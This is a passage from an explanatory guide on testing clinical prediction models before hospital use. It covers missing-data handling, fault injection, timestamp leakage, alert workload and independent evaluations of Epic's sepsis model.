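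The bias in estimated performance depended mainly on the method used in testing rather than in development. A hospital can therefore test a bought model with the gap-filling rule it will use on the ward, even if the vendor developed the model differently. Such a test would give a realistic estimate of performance but would not undo the harm done by the mismatch between development and use. QRISK, a widely used British score for cardiovascular risk, has this mismatch. Its developers used multiple imputation that included the outcome, which suits a model that will be used on complete data, but the software fills gaps with averages. Tsvetanova and colleagues think there should ideally be two models, one for patients with complete data and one for the rest.

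In the 2021 review of NICE-recommended models, only three of the 23 models handled missing values consistently throughout, and about half of the development papers did not report how missing values were handled.

*Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations* (Martin, Bladon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "ideal" performance, where every patient has complete data, from "pragmatic" performance, where some do not. A vendor may report only one of these figures, and the hospital needs the pragmatic one. The hospital should also ask whether the developers had enough patients, because standard sample-size formulas assume complete data. In some of the paper's 240 simulated scenarios, developers needed up to twice the usual minimum number of patients to match the performance they would have achieved with complete data.

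### How much a better method gains

More sophisticated methods often bring only a modest benefit. *Real-time imputation of missing predictor values in clinical practice* (Nijman, Hoogland and colleagues, 2020) used data from two groups of cardiovascular patients to compare mean imputation with a personalised method, which estimates each missing value from everything else known about the patient, including information that the prediction model does not use. The c-index, a measure of ranking like the AUROC, was 0.70 with the personalised method and 0.68 with mean imputation. The calibration slope, which is ideally 1 and falls below 1 when predictions are too extreme, was 1.01 with the personalised method and 0.92 with mean imputation. Calibration got worse when the team learned the imputation from one group and used it on the other, so a hospital should re-estimate a vendor's imputation equations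 on its own patients.

Nijman, Groenhof and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time imputation of missing predictor values improved the application of prediction models*, found personalised methods particularly useful when several values were missing at once. But Berkelmans and co-workers found that, in Swedish and Scottish diabetes registries, filling gaps with the median ranked patients about as well as complex methods did. The methods differed only when the researchers deleted values of age, the most important predictor. Lactate is one of only two inputs in the invented model, so that result gives the hospital little reassurance about using the median for missing lactate values.

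Imputation also cannot supply information that the record lacks. In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, the researchers tried to predict systolic blood pressure from all the other predictors, which explained only 11% of its variation. Because the estimates were uncertain by about 37 mmHg either way, the researchers excluded the 761 patients with no reading. The hospital can run the same check by hiding known lactate results and seeing how well blood pressure predicts them, but this shows only how well the prediction works for patients whose lactate somebody chose to measure.

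Digitale and colleagues compared methods in a setting with far more measurements. They used 99 variables from 886 patients to predict when a child could safely come off a ventilator. They first filled every gap to create a complete dataset, so that they would know each value they later deleted. They then deleted values in different amounts and for different reasons, making 300 incomplete versions for each of two outcomes.

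Carrying forward the last recorded value gave the most accurate replacements and generally the best predictions, although its predictive advantage averaged only 1.28%. Gradient-boosted trees that handled missing values without imputation also performed reasonably well. The amount of missing data affected performance more than the reason it was missing.

The comparison somewhat favoured carrying values forward, because the researchers had filled many of the original gaps from neighbouring measurements. It was still among the best methods when they looked only at values that were originally recorded. The bigger problem is that the result may not hold outside intensive care. Nurses there reassess a child at least every four hours, so the last value is usually recent, and a doctor who expects an important change will repeat the test. On an ordinary ward, the last lactate may be days old, and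 many patients have never had one measured.

### Whether clinicians accept a filled-in value

*The use of imputation in clinical decision support systems* (2024) tested personalised imputation by having 17 clinicians use cardiovascular software on three invented cases. In one case the software gave no risk estimate because data were missing, in another it filled in the missing values and gave an estimate, and in the third the data were complete. The clinicians found the filled-in values reasonable but were not comfortable with the resulting risk estimate, and thought its confidence interval was too wide for reliable decisions. They saw more use for imputation in teaching, research and giving information.

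Those wide intervals may well have been accurate. A vendor could make clinicians more comfortable by showing a single number, but that would only hide the uncertainty. In the invented case, "11.9%" looks precise, but the multiple imputation draws gave risks from 4.7% to 26.9%. With so few clinicians and no real patients, the study cannot show how staff would respond on a ward. Its results suggest that, before the software displays uncertain estimates, the hospital should decide what staff should do with them.

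### How a model changes the testing habits it learned from

A missing indicator works only while doctors keep ordering tests for the same reasons. Groenwold calls this problem "the curse of knowing". Once doctors learn that a model uses cholesterol, they may order the test for patients they would not have tested before. A missing result then no longer means what it did in the development data.

To show the effect, Groenwold simulated 20,000 patients with one measurable predictor and one hidden one. Both affected the outcome and the chance of a measurement, so a missing value carried information about the hidden predictor. A model with a missing indicator then made predictions for another 20,000 patients under four testing habits:

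| Who gets the measurement once the model is in use | AUROC | Average error in predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| The same kinds of patients as before | 0.699 | 0.4 points too low |
| Everybody | 0.663 | 10.4 points too high |
| A random half | 0.541 | 2.4 points too low |
| Nobody | 0.500 | 15.1 points too low |

A model developed and used with no missing values had an AUROC of 0.663. The model with the missing-value indicator did better than this while measurement habits stayed the same, but little better than chance when values were measured at random.

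Multiple imputation kept an AUROC of 0.663 when half the values were missing at random, but that comparison is too favourable because the imputation used the outcome, which a hospital does not know for a current patient. The results also come from one artificial dataset, so the size of the drop does not carry over to real models.

The same thing could happen in the invented hospital if its model included the indicator with a coefficient of −1.08. An untested patient with a heart rate of 101 has an estimated risk of 3.8%. If nurses learn that the model uses lactate and start sending samples for everyone, and this patient's result is an ordinary 2, the estimate jumps to 10.3% and triggers an alert, even though nothing about the patient has changed. Across 6,000 previously untested patients, this could produce many false alarms.

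Groenwold expects testing habits to change less when the model runs inside the records system and staff don't know its inputs, and more when they use a score chart that lists them. This is a drawback of the readable models recommended earlier. Hiding the formula would be a poor remedy, because nurses could no longer check an alert against the patient. It makes more sense to use a model that doesn't rely on who gets tested. Sisk and colleagues similarly advise against missing indicators when the gaps in the development data depend on the outcome and the model will later receive complete data. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data*, a simulation based on falls in older adults, found no overall benefit from indicators.

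### A rule for the deterioration alert

A model can handle missing values differently for different inputs. *Protocol for development and validation of postpartum cardiovascular disease (CVD) risk prediction* describes plans to treat an unrecorded diagnosis as absent, use missing indicators for tests whose absence may be informative, and reserve multiple imputation for predictors that should always be available when the model is used.

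For lactate, the invented hospital's best starting point is probably regression imputation from blood pressure and other vital signs, which nurses already record for almost everyone. The developers would have to build and test the model with the same equation. Because the equation comes from tested patients, it may overestimate lactate in patients whom doctors had good reason not to test, so the hospital should check false alarms in that group separately. The lactate value should also be labeled on the screen as an estimate.

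The software could also recommend a blood test when the result could change whether it raises an alert. At a heart rate of 80, the model's predicted risk reaches 10% at a lactate of about 3.6. If the plausible range for the patient with low blood pressure is 2 to 6, the result could fall on either side of that value, so the software should recommend a test. For a patient with a heart rate of 60 and a plausible lactate of no more than 4, the predicted risk would be at most 5.7%, so the software would not raise an alert whatever the result.

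## Testing the model on missing, late and wrong data

A model's rule for missing values has to keep working when the reason for the gaps changes. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients. Doctors test 400 of them for lactate, and 40 of the 400 deteriorate. Of the 600 untested patients, 12 deteriorate, or 2%. A model with a missing-value indicator could learn from these records to give every untested patient a 2% risk, which is right as long as doctors decide whom to test.

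Then the laboratory's computer fails, and no results reach the record for the next 1,000 patients. The model gives each of them a 2% risk, which implies that 20 will deteriorate, but 52 do. The failure doesn't make the 400 patients whom doctors would have tested any less ill, but none of them triggers an alert.

Overall accuracy on old data would not reveal this. Even a model that used only whether each patient had a test would have an AUROC of 0.69 on the first 1,000 patients, falling to 0.5 in the outage. But a three-day outage affects only about 80 of a year's 10,000 admissions, too few to change the annual figures much. The laboratory may also enter the delayed results afterwards, leaving no gap in the stored record. The hospital therefore has to create the faults on purpose in a copy of its records.

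### List the inputs

The test starts with a list of every input, its source, its delay and how often it is absent. For the invented model, it might look like this:

| Input | Source | Delay before the software has it | Usually absent for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | Laboratory | One hour after the blood sample | 60% of patients |
| Heart rate | Nursing entry | Up to eight hours | 1% of patients |
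| Blood pressure, used to estimate a missing lactate | Nursing entry | Up to eight hours | 1% of patients |

The list shows which inputs will fail together. If the laboratory system goes down, the software can still estimate lactate from blood pressure, but if nursing entries stop, it loses both heart rate and the blood pressure it needs for that estimate.

Data-quality frameworks can serve as checklists for this step. *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (Schwabe, Becker and colleagues, 2024) presents one built from a systematic review. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, its five dimensions include the measurement process, timeliness and representativeness. Other frameworks add plausibility and agreement between sources. These frameworks describe faults in the data, but a hospital also needs to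 know how each fault affects its model's output.

### Rebuild the record as it stood

A laboratory result has at least two times, when the sample was taken and when the result became available. A fair test uses a result only if both times come before the prediction. *EHR2Trace* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose thyroid sample was taken 40 hours after admission and whose result arrived at 48 hours. A prediction at 44 hours must not use that result, although a file sorted by sample time would place it before the prediction.

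A poor model can look excellent when it is tested on data that would not have been available at the time of prediction. Yang and colleagues trained a model to predict death using diagnoses timestamped earlier than anyone could have known them. Its AUROC was 0.965 on test records with the same timestamp error, but 0.642 on records limited to what was available at the time. A model trained without the error reached 0.829 on those limited records.

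Such leaks are common in research. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) cites a review of 92 studies that used MIMIC, a public collection of hospital records from Boston, to predict events during a hospital stay. In 37 of them, the inputs included diagnosis codes that the hospital finalised only after discharge. The effect of leaks varies between models. In *EarlyDx* (2026), a test of AI-generated emergency diagnoses, removing results that were not yet available lowered the main accuracy score from 0.546 to 0.512. In *TWICE* (2026), correcting the times of clinical notes lowered the average AUROC only from 0.8444 to 0.8434.

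Even a carefully rebuilt record can differ from the live feed. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) studied a model that predicts infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that spreads in hospitals. For almost a year, the model scored patients at the University of Michigan's hospital from live data, and clinicians did not see the scores. The researchers then reran it on the same 26,864 hospital stays using data from the research database. The AUROC was 0.783 on the database and 0.767 on the live feed, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

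The averages did not show the larger problems. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between the two sources at least once. The live system also failed to run on 10 of 356 days. The two risk scores were at least 0.5 apart in 46 stays, 41 of which included many days when the live system had failed.

Ötles and colleagues looked for the inputs responsible by replacing one group of live inputs at a time with the database version. Replacing medication history raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787 in the first half of the study, and no other group added more than 0.005. A hospital can use this method to decide which data feed to repair.

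### Remove inputs singly, then in blocks

The testers next delete one input at a time and rerun the model. They then delete whole groups of inputs, such as all laboratory results or all nursing entries.

Researchers ran this kind of test on a model a hospital was already using to predict delirium, a state of sudden confusion. They simulated five data sets with different amounts of missing data and compared the predictions with those from complete records. The combination of procedures and demographic data came closest to the complete-data result. For patients with neither laboratory results nor nursing assessments, a model trained for that situation did significantly better than the one in use.

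Missing data are normal for a patient who has just arrived. The live delirium model in *Machine learning-based delirium prediction in surgical in-patients* makes a prediction at admission and recalculates it on the first and second evenings, when more nursing and laboratory data are available. The invented hospital should test its model separately on the first hours of a stay.

Sensitivity can fall sharply as more inputs go missing. *Machine learning models for predicting hepatocellular carcinoma development* reports a liver cancer model that identified 83% of cases when no inputs were missing and 63% when up to four were allowed to be missing. The 83% figure is based on few cases and has an uncertainty range of 54% to 100%. The gaps also arose naturally, so patients with incomplete records may have been harder to classify for other reasons. Deleting inputs from complete records avoids this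 problem because the model is tested on the same patients each time.

Many developers delete values at random instead. *Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings*, for example, describes masking a random 30%, 50% and 70% of the inputs still present in its test data. Random deletion is easy to do, but it understates the effect of an outage. If a model uses ten laboratory results and testers delete 30% of values at random, fewer than one patient in 100,000 loses all ten. The model can often use the remaining results to make up for a missing one, but it can't do this when an outage removes all ten for every patient.

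The same is true of the 1,000 patients at the start of this section. A real outage lowers the number of events the model predicts from 52 to 20, but deleting a random 30% of the 400 lactate results would lower it only to about 42, which makes the fault look moderate.

### Change who gets tested, and when

Testing a model by deleting values does not show how it will perform if doctors change which tests they order or when they order them. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined how well these habits predict three-year survival, using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, simply having had the test was associated with survival, after adjustment for age, sex and race. The study compared the timing of the order with the test result for 174 tests, and timing predicted survival better for 118 of them.

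The time of a white blood cell test can indicate how ill a patient is, even when the result is normal. Among patients tested at 4 am, 85.4% of those with a normal count survived. Among patients tested at 4 pm, 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count survived, as did 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one. Doctors rarely order blood tests at 4 am unless a patient is already ill. Whether the patient was in hospital or at a clinic explained only part of the pattern.

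If a model associates early-morning blood tests with illness and the hospital moves routine tests to that time, healthy patients will look sick to the model. Testers should therefore shift the order times in copies of the records and measure how much the predictions change. If the model uses missing-value indicators, they should also simulate a policy of testing everyone.

The reasons data go missing also differ between hospitals. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, studied this problem in two places with similar patients. They proved that, in a simple case where values go missing at random and nothing in the data marks the gaps, the best linear model for one place can do arbitrarily worse in the other than predicting the average for everyone. Jeanselme (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, extended the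 idea to changes in how often staff observe patients.

A vendor's average across many hospitals can hide poor handling of missing data at individual hospitals. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used intensive care records from 82 hospitals. Its method gives each patient a set of possible outcomes (death, survival or both) that should include the true one 90% of the time. The study tested setting separate cut-offs for patients with and without a particular measurement. With the test hospitals pooled, this cut the worst group's error from 4.0 to 2.1 percentage points for one of the three models. When each hospital was assessed separately, the improvement was smaller for all three models, and one did worse than with a single cut-off.

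Pooled results can hide errors at individual sites, partly because opposite errors cancel. Suppose a model's prediction sets are meant to include the true outcome for 90% of patients. If they do so for 95% of patients in one hospital and 85% in another of the same size, the pooled figure is exactly 90%. The invented hospital considering the algorithm should ask the vendor for each site's results and rate of missing values.

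### Inject wrong values

Other faults supply the model with a value that is wrong. The patient with the 31% risk had a lactate of 4 and a heart rate of 110. Suppose this patient's blood pressure is normal, so that the software would estimate a missing lactate as 2:

| Fault | Lactate used | Heart rate used | Risk | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 110 | 31% | Yes |
| Wrong unit: lactate arrives in milligrams per decilitre | 36 | 110 | Over 99.9% | Yes |
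| Stale value: the software uses yesterday's lactate | 1 | 110 | 9% | No |
| Swapped code: breathing rate arrives as heart rate | 4 | 24 | 1.4% | No |
| Shifted time stamp: the result seems to come from the future, so the software discards it | 2 (estimated) | 110 | 14% | Yes |

The wrong unit is probably the least dangerous of these faults, because staff would soon notice an alert for every tested patient. Missing alerts are harder to notice, and *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* says they can go undetected for long periods. It lists changed data codes among the common causes. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, based on investigations in the US Veterans Affairs health system, describes inactivated radiology codes that failed to trigger notifications to clinicians.

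Stale data caused BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure, to fail silently in an intensive care unit in Bern. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) analyses the model's logged inputs and predictions from the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed. The average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate result was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A clinician could easily have taken the falling score as a sign of recovery.

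BEACON's developers tested for this by simulating evenly spaced measurements and found only a minor effect. But their analysis excluded moments when lactate or blood pressure was missing, which is when old values matter most. A stress test has to include such records, even if they are awkward to analyse.

Noori and colleagues conclude that the model partly uses a recent test as a sign that doctors are worried. But the Bern figures come from 72 patients, and those with old results may also have looked healthier in other ways. An injection test could separate the two explanations by making a patient's lactate result older while leaving every other input unchanged.

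Testers can find some faults without knowing the correct risk for any patient. In metamorphic testing, they change an input and check whether the output moves in the expected direction. For the invented model, a higher lactate should never lower the risk. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) describes a pilot that reversed the sign of every blood pressure reading in both the training and the test data. The AUROC may not reveal this fault, because a model retrained on the reversed readings can learn the reversed relationship and rank patients as well as before. Testers should be able to expose it by raising the blood pressure and checking which way the risk moves.

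It also helps to compare the data that reach the model with the original record. Yang and colleagues planted 28 faults in converted records, and their software found all of them using 55 checks. Without the 21 checks that compared the output with separately stored evidence, the software found only 13. The researchers chose the faults themselves, so the checks might miss others, but the difference suggests that checking format and row counts is not enough.

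Systems built on language models need the same tests. In *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), AI agents answered clinical questions by searching hospital records. Their average success rate fell from 62.2% on clean questions to 37.9% when the researchers introduced errors into the records or the questions.

### Report every condition and patient group

For each fault, the testers should report calibration, sensitivity and the number of alerts as well as AUROC. For example, when one hospital ran a delirium model on live patients, the model's AUROC of 0.86 was as good as in earlier tests, but its calibration was poor.

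Results for separate patient groups matter because some groups' records have more gaps. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) compared what American patients said about their health with their medical records. For 29 of 37 conditions, patients who had delayed care or struggled to afford it were more likely to have the condition missing from their record. The researchers then built a model to predict new type 2 diabetes within two years. It found 66.4% of cases among patients with ordinary access to care, 57.0% among those who had delayed care and 58.2% among those with cost problems. The AUROC did not differ significantly between the groups, so reporting only that figure would not have shown this difference.

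Adding patients' self-reported conditions raised sensitivity to 69.4% in the group with cost problems, which suggests that incomplete records caused much of the shortfall. Only about 300 people in the whole sample developed diabetes, so the exact figures are uncertain and the published margins of error, which are below one percentage point, look too narrow.

Testers can accidentally hide gaps in the data if they keep only complete records. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) found that the sickest group of surgical patients it compared had laboratory results on five times as many days as the healthiest. Requiring plenty of data therefore selects sicker patients. *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records* (Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar distortion in the racial and ethnic mix.

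### Check what staff would see

For every fault, the testers should note whether the software warns the user, withholds its estimate or gives one as usual. The FDA recommends that exempt software disclose missing and corrupted inputs, which is a sensible standard for any product.

A tool that often gives no estimate is of limited use. PREDICT v3, a calculator for breast cancer survival, gives no result when a mandatory input is missing. This affected about a quarter of patients in one data set described in *Transfer Learning and Machine Learning for Training Five-Year Survival Prognostic Models*. *Study protocol for the design, implementation, and evaluation of the STRATIFY* tool describes a fallback model for every combination of missing risk factors. The tool is for emergency patients with heart failure, and it has these models because doctors need an answer before all the results are back.

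The invented hospital could combine these responses. During a laboratory outage, the software would fall back on its labelled estimate of lactate. If nursing entries stopped too, it would show "no estimate" and an instruction for the ward to return to its usual checks. It should also reject a lactate of 36 and flag a heart rate of 24 for checking, but range checks cannot detect that a lactate of 1 is from yesterday, because the value itself is normal. The software therefore has to display the age of each result and stop using it after an agreed time.

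### Set the pass mark

The hospital should set its pass marks before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to excuse poor ones. One yardstick comes from *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a review of 84 studies, which found that AUROC was on average 0.037 lower at new hospitals than in the developers' own tests. A data fault that lowers AUROC by more than this does more damage than a typical move to another hospital.

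AUROC cannot be the only criterion, because it can stay the same while the alerts disappear. A more useful measure is the number of deteriorating patients the model would no longer flag, which depends on both how severe the fault is and how long it lasts. In a three-day outage, about four patients deteriorate, and the model would normally have flagged two or three of them. If a changed laboratory code stops the alerts for six months before anyone notices, about 250 patients deteriorate in that time, and the model would normally have flagged 150 of them.

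The hospital should therefore set its strictest pass mark for data loss that goes unreported. It could refuse any model that fails to warn staff within an hour of losing a whole block of data, however good its other results. For everyday gaps, such as a patient with no lactate test, it could require a sensitivity of at least 55% and no more than 1,800 alerts a year, compared with the promised 60% and 1,500.

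Testing the model on small patient groups takes more than one year of data. With 500 deteriorating patients, an estimated sensitivity of 60% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. With 50 such patients, the margin is about 14 points, so a pass would be weak evidence that the model works for that group. The hospital can pool several years of records or ask the vendor for results from similar hospitals. Comparing results for the same patients with and without a data fault also measures the fault's effect more precisely than comparing two different sets of patients.

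## Fitting the model into clinical work

A model can pass every data test and still go unused because nobody opens the screen that shows its output. To check for this, the hospital can follow one prediction from the calculation to the bedside. It should record who sees the output, when and on which screen, what that person can do about it, and what other work they put off to respond.

### From the prediction to the bedside

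A common checklist for this is the "five rights" of decision support, which the informatics specialist Jerome Osheroff helped to popularise. The software should give the right information to the right person, in the right format, through the right channel, at the right time. The slogan leaves open what is right for a particular ward, so the hospital has to fill it in. For the invented deterioration alert, it might look like this:

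| Right | Weak design | Better design |
|---|---|---|
| Information | "High risk" | "31% risk", the lactate and heart rate with their times, and the agreed next step |
| Person | Everyone who opens the record | The rapid response nurse on duty, with a named deputy |
| Format | A pop-up that blocks the record until someone closes it | A message with buttons for "going now" and "already being treated" |
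| Channel | A column on a desktop list | The phone the nurse carries |
| Time | The next morning's review | Within minutes of the reading |

(A rapid response team is a group of staff with critical-care skills who come to a ward when a patient gets worse.)

Lead time is the interval between an alert and the event it predicts, and every step on the way to the bedside uses up some of it. Suppose a nurse takes a heart rate that is enough to trigger an alert six hours before a patient deteriorates. The nurse enters it two hours later, and the software takes another 15 minutes to recalculate the risk. The response nurse reads the message 30 minutes after that and spends 20 minutes on the assessment. A doctor arrives 40 minutes later, with two and a quarter hours left before the patient deteriorates. Entering readings at the bedside would save two hours, while faster software could save at most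 15 minutes.

### The work that alerts create

The invented model flags 1,500 patients a year, or about four a day. If each alert takes 20 minutes, staff spend 500 hours a year to find 300 true cases, or 100 minutes per true case. That averages 82 minutes a day, but alerts don't arrive evenly. Even if they came at random, about 21 days a year would bring eight or more. A nurse who leaves a medication round to answer an alert delays other patients' medicine, so the hospital should decide beforehand which tasks can wait.

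These figures count each patient once. Software that recalculates the risk every 15 minutes could send 48 alerts for a patient who stays above the threshold for 12 hours. If all 1,500 patients did so, the hospital would get 72,000 alerts. Developers therefore silence repeat alerts. At Duke University's hospitals, a deterioration model pages staff and then snoozes all notifications about that patient for six hours, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation. With that rule, the invented hospital would get about 3,000 alerts, which would take 1,000 hours of work if staff assessed the patient each time. Silencing alerts is risky because a patient whose risk is 11% when the nurse visits could be at 40% two hours later, so a large rise should trigger a new alert even during the snooze period.

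Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore all alerts, including correct ones, after receiving many unhelpful ones. Much of the evidence comes from prescription warnings. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of these warnings. In primary care, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder during a visit. For machine-learning alerts, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, cite typical response rates of only 6% to 45%, unless a hospital employs dedicated staff.

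Overriding an alert can be the right decision. Four in five of the invented hospital's alerts are false, and a nurse who looks at the patient and dismisses one of those has done the job properly. The hospital should therefore count unopened alerts separately from those a nurse reviewed and rejected.

Alert fatigue can cancel out a gain in sensitivity. Suppose the hospital lowers its threshold so that the model flags 380 of the 500 deteriorating patients instead of 300, and the number of alerts doubles to 3,000. If staff respond to 80% of alerts before the change and 60% after it, they reach 240 deteriorating patients before and 228 after. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department alert whose developers accepted a sensitivity of 76%, just short of their 80% target, to limit false alarms. They did so because an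 earlier tool at their hospital had raised so many false alarms that clinicians disengaged.

The alert load can also grow without any change to the software. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first covid-19 admission, because nurses said they were getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* points out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when resources are short. More than a quarter of patients in hospital with covid-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so even an accurate model would have produced many alerts.

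### What happened with the Epic sepsis model

The alerts that Michigan paused came from the Epic sepsis model. Epic Systems, which sells the records software that many American hospitals use, released the model in 2018. The original version is a type of logistic regression that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100.

A University of Michigan team including Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh published the first independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model in 2021, using about 38,500 hospital stays. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the threshold Michigan used, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, and its positive predictive value was 12%.

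Even those figures overstate the model's benefit, because clinicians were already treating many of the patients it caught. Only 7% of the sepsis cases were patients whom the model flagged and clinicians had not treated promptly. Staff would have had to assess nearly 40 flagged patients to find one such case.

Epic replied that the analysis left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said that Michigan's threshold was low, and better suited to a rapid response team that wanted to flag many patients than to ward doctors and nurses. Epic is right that the threshold should suit whoever responds to the alerts. However, a higher threshold would have missed even more cases than the 67% missed at Michigan's, and changing the threshold doesn't change the AUROC.

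Much of the gap between the two sets of figures came from how Epic defined sepsis. It identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the developers had in effect trained the model to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when.

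Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters. They took 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and scored the model three times. Each time they used the patient's highest score up to a cut-off, and they moved the cut-off earlier:

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
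| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test counted as signs that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. The original model used antibiotics as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already started treatment.

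An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than chance, but copying clinicians may not explain the whole fall, because an earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that did not use clinicians' orders, and its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. Their scoring method may also be a little harsh, because patients without sepsis generally had longer to reach a high score. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, while a typical stay without sepsis lasted more than three days.

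In response, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that other organisations had used the same model with different workflows and reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. Kamran and colleagues cite another evaluation that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. These results can all be true, because a hospital that introduces an alert often also retrains its staff and reorganises its response. A buyer therefore cannot tell from them what the score itself contributed.

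### The revised version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It consists of many small decision trees, which Epic adjusts using each hospital's own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. They set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of cases and also measured performance before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

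| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold score for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead over clinicians, in correctly flagged cases | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

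The new version beat the old one at every site, and it lost little accuracy when the researchers removed predictions made after clinicians had acted. But a hospital can't copy another hospital's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases.

The 60% sensitivity at Michigan also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count available. Wong and colleagues excluded them because Epic advises ignoring scores from that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity to about 42%.

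Alerts were live during the study, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. Sepsis counted as present only if a patient had both of these as well as organ dysfunction, so some alerts may have been counted as correct partly because they prompted the orders. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new version went live, which suggests the effect was small, although the sites had already been using alerts from the old version.

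Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours cut the number of alerts substantially but did not make them more accurate. A hospital should also check which version of the model it has, since more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

### Scoring only the predictions that came in time

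The Epic studies suggest a test for any alert, which is to count only the predictions made before staff had acted. For the invented model, the hospital could run it on old records as follows:

1. Find the first sign in each record that staff were worried, such as a call to the response team, an urgent review by a doctor or an order for a lactate test.
2. Discard every prediction after that time.
3. Count an alert as useful only if it leaves enough time to respond, for example 30 minutes.
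4. Give patients who did not deteriorate a similar length of time in which to trigger an alert, so that long stays do not distort the comparison.

Suppose this shows that staff were already acting on 180 of the 300 deteriorating patients when the alert appeared. The model then gives useful warning of 120 patients, or 24% of the 500 who deteriorate. Only 8% of its alerts are useful, and staff spend 250 minutes handling alerts for every useful one, compared with 100 minutes if all 300 are counted. The "already being treated" button, or a rule that suppresses alerts for those 180 patients, would save 60 hours of staff time a year.

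The hypothetical model may do badly here because one of its two inputs is lactate, which doctors often measure when they are already worried. But some lactate tests are routine, and a doctor who ordered one may not have seen the result. The hospital should report the figures both with and without counting a lactate order as a sign of suspicion, and read a sample of the records to see which version is more accurate.

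The choice of event matters as much as the cut-off. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read summaries of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a standard research definition. An alert two hours before the patient meets that definition could therefore come five hours after a doctor would have started treatment. All eight patients had sepsis, though, and clinicians on a ward also have to avoid treating people who don't.

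An alert can also come too early. At Emory the new Epic model typically gave less than two hours' warning of sepsis, but at Oregon a quarter of the correct alerts came more than 81 hours ahead. A nurse who responds to an alert more than three days before the patient develops sepsis will probably find nothing wrong, and may trust the next alert less.

### Systems built around a response

After feedback from clinicians, the developers of TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System for sepsis, delayed early alerts until the patient had a sign of organ dysfunction that staff could check for themselves. Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used the system. Most could not explain how its method differed from the simple rules it replaced, but they had come to trust it through experience, colleagues' recommendations and contact with the development team. They rarely had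 time to explore which inputs had mattered.

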